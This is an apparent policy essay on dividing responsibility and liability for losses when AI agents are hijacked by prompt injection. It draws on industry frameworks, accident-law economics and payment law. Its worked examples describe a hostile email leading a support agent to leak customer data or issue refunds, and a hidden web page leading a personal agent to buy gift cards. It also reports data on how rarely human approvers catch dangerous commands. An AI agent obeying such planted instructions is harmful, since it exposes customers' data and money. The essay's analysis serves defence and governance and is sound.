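Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) breaks an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around it), the tools the agent can use, and the environment, which determines the files and systems it can reach. Anthropic warns that a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment can undermine a well-trained model. It asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent, but does not name an owner for each part.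 In the retailer's chain, the model provider controls the model, the retailer decides what data to make available, and the software firm controls nearly everything else.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, takes a similar position. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls agent security a shared responsibility of model developers, deployers and users, each of whom should make deliberate choices "as appropriate". This is hard to disagree with, but it gives little help in dividing responsibility among them.

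OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes agents that a company runs on its own infrastructure from agents that run on a provider's platform. On a provider's platform, the provider often does more of the work of securing the service and keeping customers' data separate. The company using the agent still decides who may invoke it, what it may access and when a person must approve an action. If the platform stores passwords or access keys, it has to protect them, while the company has to limit what they give access to. In both arrangements, OpenAI holds whoever deployed the agent responsible for the outcome. As a supplier, OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, though it may still be right.

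OpenAI's guide also offers a useful way to decide where controls belong, which is to identify an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing the agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For refunds at the retailer, that is €200. For information, it could be sending a stranger's address to the attacker, which nobody can undo and which the retailer would miss if it looked only at the refund limit.

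### The Coalition for Secure AI's five layers

The most detailed attempt to allocate responsibility across the whole chain is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project whose contributors include Anthropic, Cisco, IBM and Meta. The framework, which CoSAI's governing board approved in May, divides an AI system into five layers. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the example.

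| Layer | What it covers | Main party in the retailer's chain |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Policies, compliance, staff training | Retailer |
| AI Information | Data, and who or what may see it | Retailer |
| AI Application | The product, its tools and its safeguards | Software firm |
| AI Platform | Hosting and serving the model | Cloud platform |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing, disclosing weaknesses | Model provider |

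CoSAI divides responsibility differently depending on how the customer obtains the system, using the three cloud categories and a fourth for platforms that specialise in running agents.

CoSAI's worked example closely resembles the retailer's case. A prompt injection gets past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers from one another, which limits how far the damage can spread. The application developer is accountable for guardrails, input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could see and having an incident plan.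 CoSAI (2026) argues in an accompanying post that this shifts the question from whose fault the incident was to which layer's controls failed and who is responsible for fixing them.

That works when one control has clearly failed. If the retailer's agent could look up any order because the software firm never restricted it, the firm needs to fix its access control. But suppose the firm had a good reason for the wide access, the filter missed the email and the model followed the instructions in it. The filter and the model both failed, but neither was held to a standard that rules out occasional failures. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and can retrain against this attack, but the next hostile email may still work.

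### Whether the Coalition keeps its own rule

CoSAI's central principle is that every component should have exactly one accountable party. In the detailed tables, that party answers for the component, while others may be responsible for carrying out the work or may support it. All 17 rows in the tables that assign individual components have one accountable party, usually the application developer or the organisation using the system.

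Other parts of the framework break the rule. The matrix for the different ways of obtaining a system has a customer row and a provider row in each layer. The provider's row reads "provider-managed" everywhere. The customer's row often reads "shared", and for infrastructure services it reads "customer-owned" in all five layers. By CoSAI's definitions, this makes the customer fully accountable for layers that the provider owns and operates. A company running an open model on rented machines could not tell from this matrix who should secure what, though a more detailed table in the appendix is clearer. The list of evidence that each party should keep has a similar problem, naming two accountable parties for three of the five layers.

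A table that assigns accountability for each kind of text entering a model would also leave the retailer uncertain. On a managed platform, the customer is accountable for user input, while accountability for retrieved documents is shared. The hostile email could count as user input, if the software firm treats the sender as the agent's user, or as a retrieved document, if the agent fetches it from a mailbox. The word "customer" is ambiguous too, since the software firm is the platform's customer and the retailer is the software firm's customer.

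These are partly drafting problems that a later version could fix. But they tend to appear where two companies control the same thing, and a rule that names only one of them would hide the shared control.

### Who answers for an agent that acts alone

CoSAI also bases accountability on how independently an agent acts. Its scale runs from L0, where the agent only supplies information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. When a person starts each action, the user or organisation is accountable. When a person only approves plans or supervises, accountability for the agent's behaviour shifts to the application developer. At L4, where people deal only with exceptions, and at L5, the developer shares that accountability with the "agentic provider", which supplies the framework that runs the agent. The deploying organisation remains accountable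 for setting the agent's boundaries and deciding when a person steps in.

There is some logic to this, because more depends on the software as people do less, and the developer writes the software. But the retailer decides whether staff start each reply or the agent works alone. If it chooses the agent, it saves wages and, under CoSAI's scale, also hands the developer accountability for how the agent behaves. The developer could reasonably object to taking on that accountability.

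The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud customers and suppliers, takes a different view. Its AI Controls Matrix distributes 247 control objectives among the cloud provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. The Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) extends this to agents and introduces an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. It sets out chains of accountability for agents that pass work to other agents. In the example, the Agent Owner would presumably be the retailer.

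OpenAI and the Alliance therefore put final accountability in roughly the same place, while CoSAI moves much of it up the chain. The two positions may be compatible if, by accountability, CoSAI means the duty to make the agent behave well and the Alliance means the duty to answer for it when it misbehaves. But because they use the same word, a retailer and a software firm in a dispute could each cite a respectable framework to claim that the other was accountable.

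Public bodies have also set out roles. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, asks organisations to keep humans meaningfully accountable for agents and addresses end users' responsibility separately. The baseline AI security standard from ETSI, a European standards body, gives the main technical duties to developers, system operators and data custodians. Its definition of a developer includes both those who create a model and those who adapt one or build a system on it. The model provider and the software firm would both be developers, so the label does not separate the two companies most likely to argue over an injection. ETSI also recognises people affected by an AI system they do not use, such as the customer who bought a lamp two years ago, whom CoSAI's eight roles leave out.

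### A map for the retailer

For an unfixable vulnerability, a responsibility map needs to show who is in charge of each control and whether that party can finish the task.

| Control | Who can change it | Can they finish the task? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's resistance to hostile text | Model provider | No |
| Filters on incoming email | Platform supplies them, software firm configures them | No |
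| Which orders the agent can look up | Software firm | Yes |
| Where the agent can send replies | Software firm | Yes |
| The refund ceiling | Retailer sets it, software firm enforces it in code | Yes |
| How long old orders stay in the database | Retailer | Yes |
| Logs and a switch to stop the agent | Software firm builds them, retailer's staff use them | Yes |
| Testing again after a model update | Software firm, once it knows of the update | Each test, but never for good |

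Most of the rows marked "yes" work like tasks in a cloud shared responsibility model. For example, someone can check whether the software firm has restricted order lookups, and if it has not, the firm is plainly responsible for the failure.

A successful attack does not show that anyone neglected the model's resistance or the filters. A model provider might do everything that current methods allow and still supply a model that obeys one hostile email in a thousand, while another might do very little and be lucky. To judge whether a provider has done its part, the table would need a standard, such as a maximum attack success rate against a named attacker or a deadline for responding to a new kind of attack. CoSAI asks model providers for reports of adversarial testing, but its framework sets no pass mark for them. Anthropic points out that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how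 well agent systems resist injection, so a pass mark would be hard to agree on at present.

The last row depends on the model behind the agent, which the software firm does not control. If the platform provider changes that model without warning, the firm's earlier tests may no longer apply. If the table makes the firm responsible for testing, it should therefore make the provider responsible for announcing changes.

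A general browsing or coding agent relies more on the model and its filters, so fewer of the important rows would contain a "yes".

### What the tables are good for

CoSAI states that its framework does not define consequences for accountability failures and leaves liability and enforcement to regulation, contracts and company policy. If the agent exposes 2 million customers' details, the framework can show that the software firm was accountable for access controls, but it does not make the firm pay any of the €4 million. The published cloud models also mostly divide tasks, and their tables do not promise compensation.

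Shared responsibility models are still worth having, regardless of who pays. Much of the harm from an injection can come after the first successful attack, while companies work out who should act. The retailer's staff might report a strange reply to the software firm, which asks the platform provider whether the model has changed, while the agent keeps answering email. If the companies have already agreed who can stop the agent and who reads the logs, they can do both within minutes and leave arguments about fault for later. CoSAI's complaint that teams fall back on finger-pointing seems plausible when several suppliers are involved.

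Filling in a table also exposes tasks that nobody has taken on, which is much better than discovering them during an attack. For example, the retailer may assume that the software firm tests each new model version, while the firm assumes that the model provider does.

The tables are also most reliable for the controls that matter most to an agent with a narrow job. For example, one company can take full responsibility for limiting the retailer's agent to the sender's own order. A software firm that reads AWS's page and restricts its agent's access will have done the most useful thing it can, even if the SQL analogy is a poor argument.

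CoSAI's lists of evidence make the assignments easier to check. For agents that act with little supervision, it asks for regular permission reviews, detailed action logs, and a test of the stop switch every month or after each deployment. A missed monthly test is much easier to prove than a failure to prevent prompt injection. CoSAI asks model providers for adversarial test results and a description of the model's known limits. A retailer without security specialists could send these lists to its suppliers almost unchanged, and a supplier's refusal to share its test results would itself be useful information.

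## Principles for deciding who should bear a loss

Suppose an email gets the retailer's agent to reveal a stranger's address, even though the software firm's access controls were sound and the filters worked as well as could be expected. A shared responsibility table does not settle who should pay, because nobody failed at an assigned task. Economists who study accidents have worked on this kind of loss for decades, starting from the point that moving a loss from one party to another does not undo it. A liability rule is useful mainly because it changes what people do beforehand, and sometimes because it moves a loss to someone who can bear it more easily.

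### The economics of accidents

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them, which means that some accidents are not worth preventing. When a court cannot tell which precautions are worthwhile, Calabresi would put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent the accident at the lowest cost, and let that party decide whether to prevent the accident or pay for it.

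An older test deals with one precaution at a time. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour should have kept an attendant on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution, $B$, with the probability of an accident, $P$, multiplied by the loss, $L$. An owner who omits the precaution is negligent if $B$ is smaller. Scholars still dispute this as a definition of negligence, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes. Precautions against prompt injection only lower the expected loss, so the useful comparison is between what a precaution costs and what it saves:

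$$B < P_0L_0 - P_1L_1$$

where 0 marks the situation before the precaution and 1 the situation after it.

The economist Steven Shavell compared two liability rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Shavell showed that when only the injurer can take care, both rules lead the injurer to take the same amount of care. A strictly liable firm takes every precaution that costs less than it saves. If courts apply Hand's test, a firm liable only for negligence takes the same precautions, because meeting the standard is cheaper than paying damages.

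Negligence leaves the losses that proper care does not prevent with the victim, while strict liability shifts them to the injurer. The difference is small for a hazard that care almost eliminates, but large for an unfixable vulnerability. If the retailer had a good reason to let its agent see every order, and used the better model, the expected loss would still be €0.38 million a year. If all of that were harm to customers, negligence would leave it with 2 million people, at an average of about 19 cents each, while strict liability would leave it with one or more of the companies. But a customer hiding from a violent former partner could lose far more from a leaked address than all the others combined.

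Whoever bears the remaining loss also has a reason to ask whether the activity is worth doing. Suppose the agent with wide access saves the retailer €300,000 a year in wages. Under negligence, a careful retailer keeps that €300,000 while its customers bear €380,000 in losses, so it runs the agent even though the losses exceed the savings. Under strict liability, the retailer would bear those losses itself and would go back to employing people. Shavell found that no liability rule can get the level of activity right on both sides, because they can't both bear all of the remaining loss.

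Deciding who should bear a loss is harder when both sides can take precautions. Victims who know they will be fully compensated have little financial reason to be careful, so strict liability works better with a defence against careless claimants. A customer who buys a lamp can do nothing about prompt injection, but the retailer can do a lot. A retailer that compensates its customers and then claims the money back from the model provider is therefore a victim that could have taken precautions.

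Liability also gives a much weaker incentive to take precautions when the liable party can't pay, as Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A software firm with €100,000 in assets can lose at most €100,000, so with the weaker model its expected payment is about €63,000 a year rather than €2.5 million. It would still spend €20,000 on a good precaution, but not €200,000, even if that removed the whole risk. Compulsory insurance for such firms would help. Another answer is to have the manufacturer cover whatever the product's user can't, an idea that De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, trace to a 2005 paper by Hay and Spier.

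### Two precautions compared

There are two main ways to reduce the expected loss. The model provider can supply the tenfold better model at an invented cost of €50 million a year, or €500 for each of 100,000 deployments. Or the retailer can have its agent's access limited to the sender's own order for €20,000 a year, mostly to pay staff to answer the emails the agent can no longer handle.

A different company has the same database and receives the same number of hostile emails, but it uses its agent to detect fraud, which saves it €5 million a year. That agent has to search every order to find patterns, so narrowing its access would make it useless.

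| Invented total cost per year (precautions plus expected loss) | Retailer's support agent | Fraud agent |
|---|---|---|
| No precautions | about €2.5 million | about €2.5 million |
| Better model only | about €0.38 million | about €0.38 million |
| Narrow access only | €20,200 | about €5 million |
| Both | €20,520 | about €5 million |

The retailer should narrow its agent's access. After that, the better model saves only €180 more, which is less than the retailer's €500 share of the cost. For the fraud agent, the better model saves more than €2 million for €500, and narrowing access costs more than it could save. The cheapest cost avoider is therefore the deployer in the retailer's case and the provider in the fraud agent's, although the model, the attackers and the database are the same.

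The retailer's half of this result assumes that the code restricting the agent has no bugs, and even a small chance of one reverses it. If that chance is one in a thousand, as in the earlier estimate, the better model saves about €2,300 a year even after the agent is narrowed, and is worth buying. The break-even point is a chance of roughly one in 6,700. Software firms can rarely be that sure of their code, so many deployers with narrow agents probably still benefit slightly from a more robust model.

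The provider also has to make one decision for all its customers, and a precaution that benefits all of them can be worth taking because of a few. If all 100,000 deployments were like the retailer's and had perfect code, the better model would save them €18 million a year in total, and the provider should not spend €50 million on it. If fifteen of the 100,000 were fraud agents, the better model would be worth the €50 million.

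### Why one rule for every deployment misfires

If the provider always paid, the retailer would have no financial reason to spend €20,000 on narrowing its agent's access. The provider couldn't narrow it, so even with the better model, the expected loss would stay at €0.38 million instead of falling to €20. If the deployer always paid, the retailer would narrow the access, as it should, but the company with the fraud agent would bear a €2.5 million expected loss that it can't cheaply reduce. That loss would affect the provider only if customers demanded a better model or a lower price.

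A rule could follow the facts of each deployment, so that the deployer pays if it left out a precaution that passes Hand's test and the provider pays otherwise. But after every incident, somebody would have to establish what the precaution would have cost. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, finds that the best rule depends on what can be learned from the record of a medical decision, and could be strict liability, negligence, a safe harbour (protection for those who meet stated conditions) or no liability at all. By contrast, Mao, Huang and Shen, in *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, find that a uniform level of liability works best for doctors whose skill nobody can observe. A court that could not tell what it would have cost a deployer to narrow its agent's permissions would be in a similar position, and might do better with a simple rule. But permissions are easier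 to observe than a doctor's skill, because the software firm can print a list of them.

### What bargaining changes

The companies can move a loss between themselves through prices and contracts, whichever of them the law makes liable first. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one model provider that sells to several competing firms. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training, each firm bargains over its fee, and each firm can then add safety training of its own. A firm's cost per unit of output is

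$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the amount of safety data the provider uses and $k$ is the amount the firm adds. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because they fit the firm's task less well, and $\beta$ measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The second term is the cost that training can reduce. The constant $a$ includes ordinary production costs and any safety costs that would remain with perfect training. Tsoy is writing about errors such as unqualified advice, not attacks, but the distinction between $a$ and $b$ is also useful for prompt injection.

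In this model, the provider may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they don't because each bargains separately. The fifteen companies with fraud agents would have the same difficulty. Dividing an existing liability between the provider and the firms doesn't change safety, because the provider raises its fees by the amount of its new liability and everyone's investment and profit stay the same.

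Placing a new liability on the provider does change investment, which then depends on the product

$$(1 - a - a_p - w)(b + b_p)$$

where $w$ is the cost of running the model, $a_p$ the part of the new liability that training can't reduce, and $b_p$ the part that it can. The reducible part encourages investment. The irreducible part makes the whole business less profitable and discourages it. A rule that charges providers for attacks they can't prevent could therefore weaken their efforts against the ones they can. That is a real cost, but it doesn't settle the matter. If the activity shrinks because it now has to pay for its own accidents, Shavell's argument counts this as a benefit whenever the accidents cost more than the activity was worth. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm to consumers.

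De Chiara and colleagues get a different result, largely because buyers in their model can't see how much the AI company has invested. In the model, a professional such as a doctor uses an AI system that sometimes invents facts, and can check its output with some effort. If the professional is liable, they check when they should, but the AI company has no reason to invest in accuracy that nobody can observe. If the AI company is liable, it invests more and the professional checks less. Holding the professional liable is better only where the checking this prompts is critical, and the case for holding the AI company liable gets stronger as the technology becomes more accurate. Prompt injection, unlike an invented fact, involves an attacker looking for weak spots, so checking may stay necessary for much longer.

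Whether it matters who is liable depends largely on whether buyers can tell a robust model from a weak one. If they can, deployers who bear the losses will pay more for robust models, and providers will supply them. Published attack success rates help somewhat, but they aren't comparable across vendors, and a retailer is unlikely to test models itself. This is a good reason to make providers bear at least some of the loss until the figures improve.

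A duty placed on only one company can also reduce another's effort. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study minimum safety standards, which are not liability rules but have similar effects on incentives. In their simplest version, the developer of a general-purpose model brings it to safety level $x$, and a specialist then raises it to $y$. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer earns $y - x^2$ and the specialist earns $y - (y-x)^2$. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 and the product reaches safety level 1. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.9, the developer does best by adding nothing, because the specialist must then supply the full 0.9, and safety falls to that level. If the regulator also requires at least 0.6 from the developer and raises the final standard to 1.2, the product reaches 1.2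 and each company earns 0.84, up from 0.75 without regulation.

Tsoy's model does not show this backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to Laufer and colleagues' cost function and partly to their omission of competition between firms. Laufer also warns, in Fast Company Middle East, that the team's model does not show whether policymakers should choose liability, audits or taxes. It does give a reason for caution about schemes that place every duty on deployers because they are closest to the harm.

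### The case for making the provider pay

The model provider knows more about the model's weaknesses than its customers do, and an improvement to the model protects all of them. The provider can also spread a loss over its customers, while a single shop might not survive one. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, develops the loss-spreading argument for physical injuries, such as those from self-driving cars. Logue proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all such injuries without anyone having to prove fault. The proposal has three conditions: of the parties that liability can influence, the business can avoid accidents at the lowest cost; consumers don't respond to the risk; and the remaining risk is insurable because accidents happen independently of one another.

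The lamp customer meets the condition about consumers because they had no say in the retailer's choice of software. The condition about insurance is more doubtful because the same email can work on many agents at once, and an insurer that can easily cover scattered accidents may struggle to cover losses that happen together. Logue rejects this kind of liability for financial advice because market losses hit everyone together, and prompt injection seems to lie somewhere between car accidents and market crashes. Logue's proposal also groups manufacturers with deployers, so it supports making the businesses pay instead of the victims, but it doesn't settle whether the model provider or the retailer should pay.

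A larger problem with making the provider pay for everything is that it would insure customers against their own choices. If 100,000 companies like the retailer all kept wide access, the expected losses would be about €38 billion a year even with the better model. The provider would have to recover this through its prices, so companies with narrow agents would subsidise those with careless ones. It could charge more for wide access or refuse to serve risky applications, but it would have to inspect its customers' systems to do so, and many customers would probably object.

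### The case for making the deployer pay

The deployer chooses to use an AI agent, decides what it is for and keeps the savings. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company is responsible when a human employee writes something false or signs a bad contract in its name. Schneier argues that if using software removed that responsibility, companies would have a reason to replace people with machines to escape the consequences of mistakes.

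This argument is persuasive about whether the retailer must answer to its customers. A shop whose clerk is tricked into giving out a customer's address can't tell that customer to sue the trickster, and it would be odd if replacing the clerk with software changed that. Customers also benefit from being able to claim against a single company whose name they know.

The comparison with an employee is weaker as a guide to who should bear the loss in the end. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) begins from the legal definition of agency, in which the agent acts subject to the principal's right of control. An employer can retrain a gullible clerk, but a retailer can't retrain the model. Different clerks also fall for different tricks, while shops that use the same model share much the same weaknesses. Schneier's examples are also mostly mistakes by the AI, not attacks on it. The argument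 is compatible with a rule under which the retailer compensates the customer first and then recovers some of the money from its suppliers.

Another argument for making the deployer bear the loss is efficiency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a securities firm with its own compliance department can reduce the risk of breaking securities law more cheaply than the developer of the general AI model it uses. This is plausible for securities law, because the firm knows the rules and the developer doesn't. The argument also applies to access controls, but not to the model's resistance to hostile text, which a compliance department can't improve.

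A deployer may not know about risks created earlier in the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when their separate components work together. A retailer that bought a support agent from a software firm might not know which model it runs on, let alone how often that model follows instructions in hostile emails. Making the retailer bear the whole loss would encourage it to ask, but would not give a small shop the skill to judge the answers.

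### Dividing the loss

If neither the provider nor the deployer should bear the whole loss, they need a principle for dividing it. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four principles for dividing legal compliance duties, though not losses: control over the system, ability to foresee the harm, benefit from the system, and capability to prevent the harm. In doubtful cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can do something about it.

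Under these principles, the software firm should bear losses from poor access controls, because it sets the controls, can foresee what a hijacked agent would do with wide access, and is able to restrict that access. The answer is much less clear when an injection succeeds despite good controls. The provider controls the model's training but can't make the model immune, and every company in the chain could foresee the attack because the laboratories and the NCSC have all published warnings. When nobody could have prevented the loss, benefit is the only one of the four principles that still helps decide who should pay, but the result depends on how one counts it. Suppose the retailer saves €300,000 a year and pays the provider €3,000 for the model. The retailer gains far more from this deployment, but the provider takes in €300 million across 100,000 deployments.

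Other schemes divide liability by technical layer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering who holds each layer of a system, so that liability for a failed layer can go to whoever controls it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would reduce a developer's liability when someone downstream removes its safety guardrails. That seems right, since a provider shouldn't be liable for the failure of a protection that its customer removed. But dividing liability by layer helps less when every layer worked about as well as it could. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* gives the example of a health chatbot that answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. Decisions at several layers contributed to the harm, but it doesn't trace back to any one of them.

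*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) instead bases responsibility on how the person and the agent were working together. If the person directs each step, the agent is a tool, and ordinary rules about defective products apply. If the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, the person resembles a client who hires an independent contractor and is usually not responsible for the contractor's methods. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. If the agent departs from any goal the person gave it, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable. If a professional follows the agent's advice, liability depends on whether the agent made its uncertainty clear. Courts would use the agent's log to decide which situation applied, and missing records would count against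 whoever was in charge of logging.

None of Yao's four cases involves an outside attacker, and the scheme doesn't suit a hijacked agent well. If the hostile email obtains a refund, the log may show a normal step in handling a complaint. If it obtains a stranger's address instead, the log shows a step unrelated to the retailer's goal. The agent then appears to have departed from its task, so the developer would pay, even if the retailer had insisted on wide access against the developer's advice. The "developer" could also be either the software firm or the model provider, and choosing between them is what most needs to be settled in the retailer's supply chain. Yao's emphasis on logs is still useful, because losses can't be divided according to conduct without them.

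Dividing a loss by fault also takes time and money, and the victim may wait for compensation while the companies argue. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) discusses the problem of "many hands", in which organisations shift blame among themselves until none is held responsible. Jurors might also set the shares of fault to influence the payout. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) tests whether mock jurors do this to trigger joint liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one responsible party and leaves that party to recover the others' shares. Joint liability protects the lamp customer well, but it can leave a careful company paying a bankrupt company's share.

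*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests handling harms with several contributors as American law handles polluted land, where each contributor is liable for its share unless it can prove otherwise. It also cites the American fund for vaccine injuries, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements without any finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could compensate victims of a prompt injection that got past reasonable precautions, without anyone having to prove which layer failed. Its effect on safety would depend on how it set contributions. If a company with a narrow support agent paid as much as one whose agent could read every order, the fund would give neither company a reason to make its agent safer.

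## What end users can reasonably be asked to carry

The argument for making deployers pay applies better to a business than to a person who runs a personal agent at home. Like a business, that person chooses the agent and decides what it can access, but has no security staff, test results or way to change the agent's code. The company that sells the agent is often the model provider, platform provider and application developer at once. The user bears any loss that this company, a bank or a shop doesn't absorb.

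Suppose one of the retailer's customers asks a personal agent to buy a new lampshade. The agent reads a page containing hidden instructions, follows them, and buys €600 of gift cards from another shop. The attacker spends them within minutes.

### What sellers ask of users

Sellers pass some of this risk to users through warnings, requests for supervision, approval prompts and contract terms. The warnings are fairly candid. OpenAI sells Dots, assistants that keep working between chats and have their own browser on OpenAI's computers. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), OpenAI tells users that its protections reduce the risk from malicious instructions "but they do not eliminate it". Sheasha (2026), of Meta, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that a personal agent such as Meta's Muse will sometimes come under attack through the data it reads.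 In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and gave users advice they can follow, rather than only stating that some risk remains. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, he advised against using ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, for important tasks or anything involving a lot of personal information.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* also asks users to supervise, by checking links and confirmation details carefully and stopping the task if the browser opens the wrong website. But Notebookcheck points out that the browser keeps working after users turn off their phones. Users can't stop a task that goes wrong while they are asleep. Dots have an activity view that lists each step, and Xcelcor suggests opening it once a week, which would be too late in the gift card case.

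Approval prompts interrupt the agent before it acts. By default, the cloud browser needs approval to open each new site, and OpenAI advises against the setting that always allows access. Dots are meant to get approval before a payment or a booking, and users have to take over to transfer money or change a password. But one approval to sign in lasts until the session expires. Muse needs approval to send an email or buy something, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), and users can let it read their mail without letting it send any.

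Meta deliberately limits how often Muse asks users for approval. Its executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start approving reflexively (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Much of Muse's protection therefore works without the user. A separate program called Sentinel controls which of the agent's requests may reach the internet, and the agent never sees real passwords. Meta also pays researchers up to $130,000 for finding a prompt injection that affects one user, but the bounty does not compensate users harmed by an attack.

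Contract terms can shift the remaining responsibility to users. OpenAI's US terms of use, effective December 2024, limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or the customer's last twelve months of fees. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made users responsible for what they typed and for actions its services took on their behalf. Courts might not enforce every such term. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance against them contrary to good faith. The terms also govern only the user's dealings with the AI company, so the user may have a separate claim against a bank.

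### Whether people catch a bad request

Approval prompts can only protect users who notice when a request is wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cited earlier. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. This shows that people read plans. It doesn't show that they would spot an attack in one, because they may often reject plans that differ from how they would have done the work.

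Anthropic then tested attention to permission prompts directly in a coding study. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier that checks actions blocked 89% of the same commands.

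The testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding human approval to the automatic check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these data to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers worked on a practice project where they had nothing of their own to lose. People may take more care with their own files, but on real projects 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with checks off. Most of these users write software, and buyers of a personal agent will on average know less about what they are approving.

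Older research on browser warnings suggests that design strongly affects whether users heed them. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to users of Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's, and through fewer than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malware and phishing. People seem able to heed a warning that is rare and usually right. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps. Participants heeded permission warnings less as they saw more of them, though the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

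In the lampshade example, a prompt showing a €600 total from an unfamiliar shop is much easier to judge than a line of code. Users may catch more than 13.6% of bad requests with a payment prompt, at least when the amount is odd. An attacker who stays near the expected price and picks a shop with a plausible name would remove these clues.

### How payment law divides an unavoidable loss

Banks have never been able to stop all payment fraud. The main rules in Europe and the United States have long capped the customer's share of the losses and left most of the rest with the bank, even when the bank did nothing wrong.

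| Rule | What the customer bears | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, second Payment Services Directive: unauthorised payments | At most €50, and nothing if the customer could not have detected the misuse beforehand | Fraud, intent or gross negligence: the whole loss |
| US, Regulation E: unauthorised transfers from a consumer account with a lost or stolen card or code | At most $50 if the customer reports the loss or theft within two business days of learning of it | Reporting later: up to $500. Not reporting within 60 days of the bank statement: later transfers without limit |
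| US, Truth in Lending Act: unauthorised credit card use | At most $50 | Nothing |
| UK reimbursement rules, since October 2024: bank transfers that a fraudster tricks a customer into making | An excess of up to £100, plus anything above £85,000 | Gross negligence, except for vulnerable customers |

American and European law treat careless customers differently. Under Regulation E, a customer who writes a PIN on the card still has capped liability, and loses that protection mainly by reporting late. Under the EU directive, a grossly negligent customer bears the whole loss, and keeping a readable PIN next to the card is given as an example of gross negligence.

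Because of that exception, an AI company's warning could give a bank grounds to refuse a refund, even if the warning protects nobody from the attack. The bank might argue that a user was grossly negligent if they chose "always allow" despite OpenAI's advice, or connected a bank account despite Altman's. This seems a stretch for a setting that the company itself offers, since gross negligence requires a significant degree of carelessness.

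### Whether a hijacked agent's payment is unauthorised

The caps for cards and accounts apply only to unauthorised payments. Whether the gift cards count may depend on how the agent paid.

If the agent obtained the customer's card details and paid without asking, the customer has a good case. In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank cannot prove consent just by showing that someone used the card. In the US, the law is less clear. Regulation E's definition of unauthorised transfers excludes those made by a person to whom the customer gave the card or code. A bank could argue that the customer gave the agent the means to pay. The customer could reply that the attacker made the payment by fraud, and that software is not a person.

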